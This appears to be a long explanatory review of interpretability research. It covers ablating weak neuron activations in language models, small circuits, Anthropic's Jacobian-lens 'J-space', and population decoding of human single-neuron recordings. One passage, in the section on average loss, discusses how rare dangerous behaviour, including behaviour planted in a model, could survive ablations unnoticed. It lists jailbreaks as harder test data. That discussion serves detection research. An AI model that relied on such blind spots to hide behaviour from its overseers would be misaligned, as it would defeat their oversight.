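Averaging accuracy over all classes can also hide the damage. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a unit lowers its accuracy on one of them from 80% to 30%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. In 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that removing one unit from a real network hardly changed overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy on particular classes. Selectivity helped to predict which units mattered to which classes. Morcos's result therefore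 holds for overall accuracy, but a test of whether a butterfly unit matters should measure accuracy on butterflies.

### Removing the weak responses

A language model alternates between attention blocks, which move information from one token to another, and blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. The "neurons" in most of the recent work are the hidden units of the MLPs. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and vector $w_i$, the block adds

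$$\sum_i a_i w_i.$$

A weak activation adds little by itself, but a layer has thousands of them. Suppose that 320 neurons in a layer have activations of 10, another 3,776 have activations of 1, and every $w_i$ has length 1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, they add up like the steps of a random walk, so the strong responses produce a total of length $10\sqrt{320} \approx 179$ and the weak ones $\sqrt{3776} \approx 61$. The strong responses dominate, although they supply less than half of the summed activation. But if every weak neuron's vector has a cosine of 0.1 with one shared direction, the weak responses together add about 378 in that direction, more than twice the length of the strong responses' total. A researcher can't tell which case holds from the activations alone, and has to remove the weak ones to find out.

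Tigges and colleagues tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, depends on its strongest responses. In each layer and for each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the original loss was 2.0, a 2.9% increase raised it by 0.058, so the typical probability of the right token fell by about 6%. That is a small drop for removing more than nine-tenths of the activations, but it is not negligible. In OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling, loss was roughly inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of training compute. By that relation, one would expect a 2.9% higher loss from training with about 44% less compute.

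The result is stronger evidence than a series of single-unit ablations would be. When a researcher removes one neuron, others can compensate, but this experiment removed all the weak responses at once, so they could not compensate for one another. Some of the weak responses may still carry the same information as the strong ones. They may also carry information that the model doesn't use but a linear probe could detect.

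A neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so the experiment does not show that 92% of the neurons are unnecessary. Deleting the same 92% for every token would presumably do much more damage.

The researchers ranked the neurons in a layer against one another on a single token, whereas a unit's weak responses are weak compared with its own strongest ones. A neuron that was never very active could therefore lose even its strongest responses. But Tigges's team also reports that, measured over its own range, a neuron has most of its influence on later layers when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is about 6% of the time. The two results are consistent.

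The result for images was very different. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* attributed only about a tenth of a ResNet-50 unit's impact to the top 2% of images. Part of the difference may come from how the experiments add up effects. That study ablated single units and ignored the signs of the effects, whereas the loss in Qwen reflects the net effect of removing everything together. The networks also differ, and nobody seems to have run both experiments on the same one.

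### Testing descriptions by what they recover

Tigges and his colleagues describe three ways neurons could have been useless for interpretation. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, so that only groups of neurons or directions meant anything. Their extreme activations might come from inputs too varied for a short description. Or no description might be precise enough to predict when and how strongly they respond. The researchers address the first possibility with the ablation and by analyzing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They address the other two with three tests of written descriptions.

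The first test was the easy comparison with random text, in which predictions from the descriptions were right 95% of the time. The second test bears directly on which responses the model uses, because it measures how much of the damage from switching off a neuron the predicted activations can undo. The score was 73%. If switching off the neuron raised the loss by 100 units and at most 80 could be recovered, this score would mean that the predictions recovered about 58. A description that fitted the top examples but missed the responses the model depends on would score much lower.

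In the third test, a language model used each neuron's description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is very good evidence for the response claim, because the description led to stronger inputs than a search of the corpus did. But as with synthesized images, the strongest possible input may be unlike anything the model normally processes. The test also doesn't measure selectivity, since a different kind of text might activate the neuron just as strongly.

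The finding that the model depends more on stronger responses makes lists of top examples more useful, because they show the responses most likely to matter. It fits Cammarata's view that most neurons have one main job, but it would also be compatible with several jobs per neuron, as long as each had its own strong responses.

### The same test in 23 models

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a single model with an unusual structure, so inneratom-ai repeated the ablation on 23 open models ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron takes part in processing every token, and six were mixtures of experts. This study instead fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

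In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons rose 36-fold, from about 37,000 to about 1.33 million, so the number needed on each token still rose.

| Dense family | Range of parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
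|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether this supports the idea that networks are "clean" depends on what someone wants to do. The share is the relevant figure for judging whether a neuron's weak responses usually matter, and it improves with size. Tracing everything behind a prediction depends on the count, and 286,000 neurons per token are too many for anyone to read. The share is also less impressive in dense models than in the original experiment. The largest Gemma 3 model could do without 78.5% of its neurons on a token, compared with 92.2% of the expert neurons in Qwen.

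The comparison between sizes is slightly biased against large models. They predict text better, so the permitted 2.9% increase in loss is a smaller absolute amount for them. It is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. The larger model may also predict details that the smaller one misses, and keeping those details might take more neurons. This could explain some of the growth in the count, though probably not a factor of 20.

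The study also found that the original figure leaves out an important part of the model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a *shared expert* that processes every token. Tigges's team left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the share that the original rule kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. This is what one would expect if the shared expert has 512 neurons, because

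$$\frac{320 + 512}{4{,}096 + 512} \approx 18\%.$$

Keeping the whole shared expert retained more neurons than necessary, though. When the study ranked all the active neurons together, the model stayed within the same limit with only 12% of them, or about 550 per layer instead of 832. A fairer summary is that the model can do without 88% of its active neurons on a given token, which is still a larger share than in any of the Gemma models.

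Routing also complicates the comparison with dense models. A dense model keeps neurons for chemistry, cooking and French grammar in the same layer, and most of them will be weak on any one token. In a mixture of experts, the router excludes most of a layer's neurons before the share is measured. The model needs a smaller share of the remaining neurons than a dense model does, even though they might be expected to be more relevant on average and the share therefore larger. This supports the original result. However, the small share doesn't prove that each neuron has a clean meaning, since there is evidence that routing makes some experts' neurons look more selective than they are. An ablation measures how few responses the model needs, and those responses could still be mixed.

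Larger mixture-of-experts models may need more neurons too. Granite 3B-A800M needed more neurons per token than Granite 1B-A400M, but mostly because it has more layers.

### What average loss can hide

All of these figures are averages over some collection of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the choice of text is crucial. Researchers took up interpretability partly to find and predict problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a method that works on familiar text has not yet done what they wanted it for. The post reports no measurements, but it lists kinds of text that would make a harder test:

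- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn as it reads
- random strings of words
- tokens and phrases known to produce strange behaviour
- system prompts and documents about how the model should behave, which developers emphasize in training
- malicious prompts and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training

Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one token in 100,000, and the behaviour depends entirely on weak responses. If removing those responses makes the model much worse at predicting these tokens, raising its loss on them by 9, the average loss rises by only 0.00009. With an original loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, and the lost behaviour would account for less than 0.2% of that. The ablation would therefore give almost the same result whether or not the dangerous behaviour survived.

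The experiment by Tigges and colleagues shows that the model doesn't need most of its weak responses to predict typical text. It also rules out that the weak responses together are essential on nearly every token. It can't establish that every weak response is noise, or that the model's behaviour on rare prompts depends on strong responses. Because 2.9% is an average, the damage could be spread evenly or concentrated in a few tokens that the model now gets badly wrong.

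Researchers could do this with existing methods, by running the same ablation on each kind of text in the list and reporting the worst-affected tokens as well as the average. They could also measure behaviour directly, such as whether the model still refuses the same requests. A model with a planted behaviour would be especially useful, because the researchers would know which rare responses to look for. If removing the weak responses made the behaviour disappear, top examples would be a poor way to search for similar behaviours.

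### Small circuits in large models

Researchers who care about one behaviour can measure that behaviour instead of the average loss. Arora and colleagues did this with subject–verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A convenient measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two words,

$$m = \text{score}(\text{are}) - \text{score}(\text{is}).$$

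The researcher then looks for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for $m$. Switching off every neuron in turn would be slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects first. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ on this sentence and $a_i'$ on "The key to the cabinet", a simple estimate of its contribution is

$$(a_i - a_i') \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}.$$

The derivative measures how sensitive $m$ is to a small change in the neuron. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Arora's team used a refinement called relevance patching. The neurons with the largest estimated effects form a candidate *circuit*, which the researchers then test by intervening on the model. A circuit is *faithful* if the model keeps most of its preference when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.

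Arora's team found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and that circuits built from plain neurons were about as sparse and faithful as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers had previously assumed that circuits this small required a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts first.

This is consistent with the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs on each token. That count covers everything that affects the probability of every possible next word, including topic, style and spelling, while the smaller count covers a single choice between two words in sentences built to isolate it. A model could use a different hundred neurons for each of thousands of such choices. The result is evidence that the model uses these neurons' responses and that the computation is somewhat localised, but only for this choice. The same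 neurons may also affect other predictions, and other neurons may also encode that the subject is plural.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports the broader finding by comparing an MLP's neurons with the features of a *transcoder*, a second network that learns to reproduce what the MLP does with a small number of active features. The researchers kept only the top neuron activations in the original MLP and found that these explained most of its computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features. Many of the transcoder's features were close copies of individual neurons. The rest varied between training runs, but they represented many interpretable concepts that no neuron matched. Someone who looked only at neurons would therefore miss some concepts, though it is less clear whether the model computes with them.

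### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Researchers usually label a neuron by the inputs that activate it. But later layers receive only the vector the neuron adds, so a researcher who wants to know what the model uses the neuron for should look at that vector too. Shone and Dunlap did this in the first of their two posts, and their neuron for the name "John" shows why the sign of an activation matters.

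In the neuron's activation, $\text{SiLU}(g) \times u$, the first factor works as a gate, which is open when $g$ is large. When the gate is open, the John neuron's activations are always negative. It therefore adds its fixed vector in reverse, as $-w$, which makes "John" more likely. Positive activations can occur when both $g$ and $u$ are negative, but $\text{SiLU}(g)$ never falls below about −0.28, so they stay small unless $u$ is very large in magnitude. Someone who collected only the highest positive activations would therefore see only responses that occur when the gate is closed.

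The post answers two further objections to studying neurons. The first is that concepts seem to change form between layers, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 10 to one in layer 20. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second objection is that facts seem to be spread across many neurons. Researchers do usually have to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

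That finding helps with the puzzle that Morcos's experiment left. If several neurons each add something relevant to an answer, removing any one of them may make no difference, even though a person can see what each one contributes. Localisation fails in this case, but many of the individual labels are still informative. Researchers therefore can't judge whether a neuron's label is right by how much damage removing it does.

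The effect of the vector a neuron adds also depends on which later components respond to it. The John neuron's effect is easy to see because its vector directly raises the probability of "John". A neuron whose vector mainly affected other neurons in the next layer would be harder to interpret this way. Shone and Dunlap translated vectors into words with the *Jacobian lens*, which takes at least the average effect of later layers into account.

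### A small part of the activity that carries reasoning

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

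The calculation starts from a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another changes slightly. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the researchers computed its average effect on the final layer at that token and all later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

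The average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction per token. Because of the averaging, the lens keeps directions that tend to make the model say "spider" across many contexts, rather than one that happens to produce the word in a single unusual sentence.

The researchers then approximated the model's activity as a combination of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, plus a remainder. They call the part that the lens directions can express the *J-space*. It accounted for less than 10% of the variance in every layer, so anyone who ranked parts of the activity by size would have ignored it.

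To find out what each part of a concept does, the researchers swapped one concept for another using either the J-space part or the remainder. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. All the changes had the same magnitude, so the J-space part's small size did not put it at a disadvantage. They counted a swap as successful if it moved the new item into the model's top five answers.

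In another test, the model had to work out an intermediate step without writing it down. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal first. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They counted a replacement as successful if the model ranked the new answer first.

| Task | J-space part's share of the concept's variance | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the remainder | The same, with the J-space part held fixed |
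|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Reasoning through an unspoken step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The remainder had some effect on reasoning, but the last column shows that most of this effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the J-space. The model had evidently been using the remainder to reconstruct the concept there. So for these tasks, the J-space component has most of the influence, although it accounts for about a tenth of the variance.

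The method selects directions for their effect on words, so changing them should change what the model says. This is a fair criticism of the naming task, where Gurnee and colleagues accept that they expected some relationship. It is a weaker criticism of the reasoning task, because "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The direction for "spider" might also have contained a little of the direction for "8", but swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then its number of legs.

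Such a small part can have a large effect because the effect of an activation depends on how strongly later components respond to it as well as on its size. A part with 7% of the variance has about 27% of the amplitude of the rest ($\sqrt{0.07/0.93}$), so later components would have to respond to it only about 3.6 times as strongly as to the rest to give it an equal effect. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that far more network components read from and write to J-space directions than to ordinary directions, in some places by a factor of about a hundred.

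How much the model relies on the J-space also depends on the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when they asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The information that the text was in Spanish must therefore also have been available outside the J-space, in a form that the model used for writing but not for answering questions.

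In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate steps in its own text.

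The same ablation changed the model's predictions much less for most tokens in ordinary documents than for the reasoning questions. This is the best available evidence for taking the objection about datasets seriously, because it shows that an intervention can nearly eliminate one kind of reasoning while barely changing most predictions of ordinary text. A small rise in average loss is therefore not enough to show that a model has kept its abilities. This result is a reason to test whether the Goodfire ablation damaged reasoning, but it doesn't show that such damage occurred, because that ablation removed weak neuron activations, not J-space directions.

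The workspace result is compatible with the finding that stronger responses matter more, because the two studies compared different things. Tigges and colleagues compared the strong and weak activations of neurons, while Gurnee's team compared two parts of the total activity, each of which combines the outputs of many neurons. A few neurons could respond strongly relative to their own ranges and write a concept into the J-space, where it would still be a small part of everything in the residual stream. Strength is therefore a useful guide to importance within one neuron's range, but a bad guide when comparing one kind of representation with another.

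The idea of a workspace comes from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processes that work without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared system that makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory, commented at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They consider the similarities important, but two of the differences they discuss matter for interpreting strong and weak responses.

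Dehaene and Naccache expect concepts to enter the brain's workspace all or nothing, although their intensity can vary once they are there. Their first draft said that Anthropic had not demonstrated all-or-nothing entry in its model. The Anthropic team then gave the model artificial mixtures of two country names, ranging from all of one to all of the other. In the early layers, the activity followed the proportions fairly smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. A weak response to "France" may therefore reflect partial evidence in an early layer, whereas later layers mostly settle on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache still regard the comparison with the brain as incomplete, partly because it is unclear whether the two systems have similar limits on how much they can hold.

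The second difference is the workspace's location. Their theory predicts that the brain has neurons suited to this role, which have long connections and are denser in certain regions. In Claude, the J-space is spread over ordinary neurons that also carry everything else. Its directions together can span nearly all the dimensions of the residual stream, so it isn't a fixed subset of them, and only the combination active at a given moment is small. Removing a single neuron would change any one of these directions only slightly, and the neuron's top examples may not reveal that it contributes to them. A researcher has to read many units together to find out which concept is in the J-space.

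## Decoding a concept from many units at once

A *decoder* estimates whether a concept is present from the activity of many units. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of activations. A probe can work well even if every unit in it looks unselective on its own, so someone who looks only at each unit's top examples can miss a concept that the units together encode clearly.

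### How weak signals add up

Suppose a layer has 400 units, and the activation of each varies from passage to passage with a normal distribution. When a passage is about deception, every unit's average rises by 0.1 standard deviations. If two groups of passages have averages that differ by $d$ standard deviations, the area under the ROC curve is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

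where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. For one unit, $d$ is 0.1 and the AUC is 0.53, barely better than chance. When a decoder adds up all 400, the shifts add up to 40 standard deviations of a single unit, but independent noise grows only to $\sqrt{400} = 20$. So $d$ is 2, and the AUC is 0.92.

The top examples would not reveal this. A unit's activation is more than three standard deviations above its usual average for 0.187% of deception passages and 0.135% of others, so passages above that level are only about 1.4 times as likely as usual to be about deception. If 1% of the corpus is about deception, 50 such passages would include an average of 0.7 about deception, compared with 0.5 in a random sample of 50. A person could read the lists for all 400 units without identifying a concept in any of them.

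The calculation assumes that the units vary independently, but real units tend to fluctuate together because they share inputs. If every pair has a *noise correlation* (a correlation that remains when the concept is held constant) of 0.01, the variance of the sum is $400 \times (1 + 399 \times 0.01) = 1{,}996$ instead of 400. Then $d$ falls to 0.90 and the AUC to 0.74. More units would barely help, because $d$ cannot exceed $0.1/\sqrt{0.01} = 1$, which gives an AUC of 0.76. Detecting a correlation that small in a single pair with 80% probability would take about 78,000 inputs.

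Correlated noise does not always hurt decoding this much. Suppose deception raises the activations of 200 units and lowers those of the other 200. If the decoder gives the second group negative weights, the shared fluctuations cancel and the AUC stays at 0.92. So the size of the correlations isn't enough to predict how well a decoder will do.

A linear decoder's flexibility is also a risk. With 400 weights and an adjustable threshold, it can almost always fit 401 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its score on new examples is evidence about the units.

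### Watching a film with 2,286 neurons

Valdez and colleagues argued for distributed coding in the human brain by counting how many objects each cell responded to. Gerken and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, tried to decode a film's content from the activity of many cells at once. Twenty-nine epilepsy patients watched all 83 minutes of *500 Days of Summer* while electrodes recorded 2,286 neurons, mostly in the amygdala, hippocampus, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex. The team labelled every frame by which main characters were visible, whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and whether there had just been a cut.

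The researchers first used the traditional method, which counts a neuron as responsive if it fires more just after something appears than just before. Only 46 neurons, or 2%, responded to the character Summer, while 193 of the 373 neurons in the parahippocampal cortex responded to camera cuts. The researchers also used each neuron's best firing threshold to predict whether Summer was on screen, but for most neurons the predictions were about as accurate as chance.

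A decoder that used all the neurons did better. The team measured its performance with *Cohen's kappa*,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of frames it classified correctly and $p_e$ is the share it would get right by chance. Kappa is useful here because some labels are very unbalanced. At least one person is visible in about 95% of frames, so a decoder that always answered "yes" would be right 95% of the time but would have a kappa of 0.

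| What the decoder had to detect | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Any person | 0.36 |
| Indoors or outdoors | 0.31 |
| Summer | 0.31 |
| Tom | 0.23 |
| Scene cut | 0.20 |
| Camera cut | 0.18 |

All of these scores were well above what the researchers got with shuffled labels, but they were modest. Summer is visible in about half the frames, so a kappa of 0.31 means the decoder was right about 66% of the time. Cuts had the most responsive neurons and the lowest scores, though this comparison is a little unfair because, for cuts, the decoder had to tell whether a brief event had happened within about the previous half second.

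The main decoder was a recurrent neural network, which can use the order in which neurons fire. For characters and locations, logistic regression did just as well with only a weighted sum. The information the decoders recovered about who was on screen was therefore simple to extract.

Neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, and so is the brain activity that goes with them, so a decoder should be tested on frames well separated in time from those it was trained on. When Gerken's team split the frames at random into training and test sets, kappa for Summer was 0.99. When they left gaps of 32 seconds between the sets, it fell to 0.31. In the random split, the decoder could match a test frame to its neighbours in the training set and reuse their label, without having learned anything general about Summer. Selecting the most useful neurons raised the same problem. When the data used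 to choose them overlapped with the test data, the best 150 seemed to reach 0.52, well above anything they achieved when the data were properly separated.

The population in this experiment is also artificial. It combines neurons from 29 people, so no brain could use the decoder's sum. Neurons from different people also can't share the noise of a single brain, which removes some of the correlations that lowered the AUC in the 400-unit example. One of the paper's reviewers made the general point that pooling can overestimate decoding performance. The team also trained a separate decoder for each patient, each of whom contributed between 30 and 137 neurons. For Summer, four of these decoders scored above 0.2, some scored close to zero, and none matched the pooled result.

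### What the unresponsive neurons contribute

Gerken and colleagues then removed the neurons that had responded to Summer and retrained the decoder. It did about as well as before, but it did worse when they kept only the responsive neurons. The decoder for camera cuts, however, did worse without the neurons that responded to cuts. The team concluded that the brain uses a population code for characters, whereas particular neurons encode cuts.

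The first result is less surprising than it seems. Suppose that 8 of the 400 units, also 2%, each shift by 0.5 standard deviations instead of 0.1. If the noise is independent and the decoder weights each unit by its shift, then $d^2$ is the sum of the squared shifts, which gives the following AUC.

| Units in the decoder | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.96 |
| The 392 weak units | 0.92 |
| The 8 strong units | 0.84 |
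| 8 of the weak units | 0.58 |

Removing the strong units hardly affects decoding, although each contributes 25 times as much to $d^2$ as a weak one. So if a decoder works with only unresponsive neurons, responsive neurons aren't necessary for decoding, but each one could still contribute more. Comparing equal numbers of each is more informative. Gerken's team found that unresponsive neurons did about as well as the same number of responsive ones within individual brain regions, but the responsive neurons were clearly better across all regions together.

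The reviewers also questioned the term "unresponsive". The test counted only increases in firing, so a neuron that stopped firing whenever Summer appeared would have counted as unresponsive despite carrying plenty of information about her. The test also didn't check whether a neuron responded only to Summer, and a neuron that responds equally to Summer and Tom is of limited use for detecting either. The researchers accepted both points and planned further analyses.

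Another reservation was that the labels overlap with each other and with simpler features of the film, such as motion. The team replied that they had trained a separate decoder for each label, but a decoder trained only to detect Summer can still use anything that tends to accompany her, including Tom, a particular room or a style of camera work. To separate these, researchers would need frames in which Summer appears without the things that usually accompany her, or a single model that includes all the features.

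One reviewer described a 2007 experiment by Quian Quiroga and colleagues with the opposite result. Patients saw separate pictures, and how well a decoder could identify the pictures depended only on the responsive neurons. The reviewer thought familiarity was the most likely explanation for the difference, since the pictures showed famous people. Gerken's team had deliberately chosen a film whose actors were not well known in Germany, and most of the patients had never seen it. Their results may therefore show how the brain represents new people before it has concept cells for them. Repeating the experiment with a film the patients know well would be a good test of this explanation.

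The team also ranked neurons by their weights in the logistic regression. The top 500 scored 0.38, better than the whole population, though a reviewer pointed out that the top 50 already scored 0.33. Few of the neurons that ranked highly in every version of the analysis were among the responsive ones. But a neuron can get a large weight without encoding the character. Suppose neuron A's activity is the concept plus some noise, $c + n$, and neuron B's activity is only the noise, $n$, so B contains no information about the concept. The best decoder computes $A - B$, which cancels the noise and leaves $c$, so it gives B as large a weight as A. In the film, a neuron that tracks brightness or motion could get a large weight for Summer in this way.

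### Categories below the threshold

In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) found information in unresponsive neurons using pictures rather than a film. As in the team's later study of adaptation, 25 patients saw 100 pictures from ten categories, such as birds and musical instruments. Of the 4,917 units recorded, 785 responded to at least one picture.

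The researchers expressed each unit's response to a picture in standard deviations from baseline and listed these numbers for all the units in a region. They measured the distance between two pictures as $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their lists. In every region, pictures from the same category were closer together than pictures from different categories. A clustering program that was not given the categories recovered them almost perfectly from the amygdala responses, with only one computer misplaced among the musical instruments. In the hippocampus, natural things were also clearly separate from man-made ones. Four measures of pixel-by-pixel image similarity did not produce these groups.

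Reber and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the units that hadn't responded to any picture, and the pictures still grouped by category. They suggest that many of these units had real responses that fell below their strict criterion, perhaps because the set didn't include the pictures that would have driven them best. A few hundred units just below the threshold could produce the same grouping as thousands of tiny shifts. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing the strongest remaining units step by step and measuring how quickly the grouping disappeared.

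They also trained a decoder to name a picture's category, using half of the pictures in each category, and it worked well on the other half. This is better evidence of an abstract code than success on new showings of the same pictures would be, because the decoder had to generalize to birds that were not in its training set. Other decoders that had to identify individual pictures confused two pictures from the same category more often than two from different categories.

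### Faces as positions in a space

These results still leave open what an individual cell contributes. Le Chang and Doris Tsao gave an influential answer for monkeys in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017). They described each face by its position $f$ in a space of 50 dimensions, which represent features of its shape and appearance. In their account, a cell in the face areas responds according to how far the face lies along one axis $k$:

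$$r = b + k \cdot f.$$

Two very different faces can produce the same response in a cell if the difference between them is at right angles to the cell's axis, $k$. About 200 cells together locate a face in the space, though no single cell identifies a person. Each cell still responds most strongly to whichever test face lies furthest along its axis, so a researcher with only 20 faces could easily mistake it for a cell dedicated to one person.

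Chang and Tsao took their findings as evidence against the idea that single cells encode individual faces. Bowers replied that they had tested the wrong faces, because the monkeys saw human strangers and no grandmother cell theory predicts a dedicated cell for someone the animal has never met. Tsao had also argued in an interview that a brain doesn't have six billion cells to spare for the six billion people it might encounter. Bowers objected that it would need cells only for the people it knows.

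Bowers is right that unfamiliar faces can't refute his theory. But the axis code explains how a brain can distinguish faces it has never seen, which dedicated cells can't do. A brain could use axes to describe every face and dedicated cells to recognize a few. Recording the same cells while monkeys look at animals they have lived with for years would distinguish his view from Chang and Tsao's.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, found a related code in people. They recorded 3,581 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 19 patients. Some responded to faces within one region of a space of visual features, regardless of whose faces they were or whether they were familiar. The region also predicted a neuron's responses to new faces. This is a strong test, because any set of faces that a neuron responds to can look like a region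 after the fact.

A neuron with a region responds to a group of similar-looking people, so it takes several neurons to identify one of them. If each region contained a random tenth of all faces, three neurons active together would narrow 1,000 faces down to about one. Cao and colleagues suggest that these neurons link visual features to memories of particular people. If so, they could supply the input to concept cells, which would explain how the same part of the brain can contain both types of neuron.

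### One map of meaning in two languages

*The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) shows how much individual neurons' responses can change while the population stays organized in the same way. Xinyuan Yan and colleagues recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons in four patients who had spoken English and Spanish since early childhood. The patients listened to stories, read phrases aloud and held conversations in both languages. Only a few neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and "amigos". A neuron's preferences among English words were a poor guide to its preferences among Spanish ones.

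The distances between words were much more stable. If the activity for "cat" was close to the activity for "dog", then the activity for "gato" was close to that for "perro". According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, this remained true when the researchers left out the neurons that responded similarly to a word and its translation.

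Both findings are possible at once because a rotation preserves distances. If $R$ is a rotation and $x$ and $y$ are the population's activity for two English words, then

$$\|Rx - Ry\| = \|x - y\|.$$

With two neurons and a 90-degree rotation between English and Spanish, a word that raises only the first neuron's firing in English, by 3 spikes per second, will raise only the second's in Spanish, by the same amount. The words that drive each neuron most strongly differ between the languages, but the distances between the words' response patterns stay the same. Yan and colleagues found that nearly the same neurons took part in both languages, but along different directions. They suggest that the different directions keep the languages from interfering with each other.

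When a decoder fails in a new setting, the concept may still be present in a different direction. If the direction that distinguishes a concept rotates by an angle $\theta$ between two settings, a decoder trained in the first keeps only $\cos\theta$ of its signal in the second. In the original 400-unit example, a rotation of 60 degrees would halve $d$ and lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76, although a decoder trained in the second setting would still reach 0.92.

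Yan cautions that the study included only four people and two related languages. A larger study from the same group, *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026), found something similar within one language. Fifteen patients listened to 47 minutes of podcasts while electrodes recorded 498 neurons. The neurons' preferences among words changed from story to story, but the distances between words were again largely preserved. About a quarter of the neurons seemed uninformative until the analysis allowed a neuron's response to meaning to depend on the surrounding words.

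Yan and Hayden also report that single neurons respond to unrelated words, and that the nouns a neuron responds to most strongly are often even less alike than randomly chosen ones. This evidence is more indirect because it relies on predicted responses. The patients heard 7,346 words, and the researchers fitted a model to those recordings to predict how each neuron would rank 50,000 nouns. The patients never heard most of the top-ranked nouns. A second model that favoured sparser codes gave the same results, which is reassuring, but recording from new patients as they hear the top-ranked nouns would be more convincing.

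### Better directions than single neurons

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit in a layer and look for directions that describe the layer's activity better than individual neurons do. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, tried this with *principal components* in AlexNet. The first principal component is the direction in which a layer's activity varies most across images. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

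In one layer near the end of the network, Dey and colleagues needed 2,782 neurons to account for 80% of the variance, but only 42 principal components. Principal components can never do worse than neurons on this measure, because the method chooses them to account for as much variance as possible. But the size of the gap shows that the neurons in this layer vary together so much that their activity mostly stays within a few dozen dimensions.

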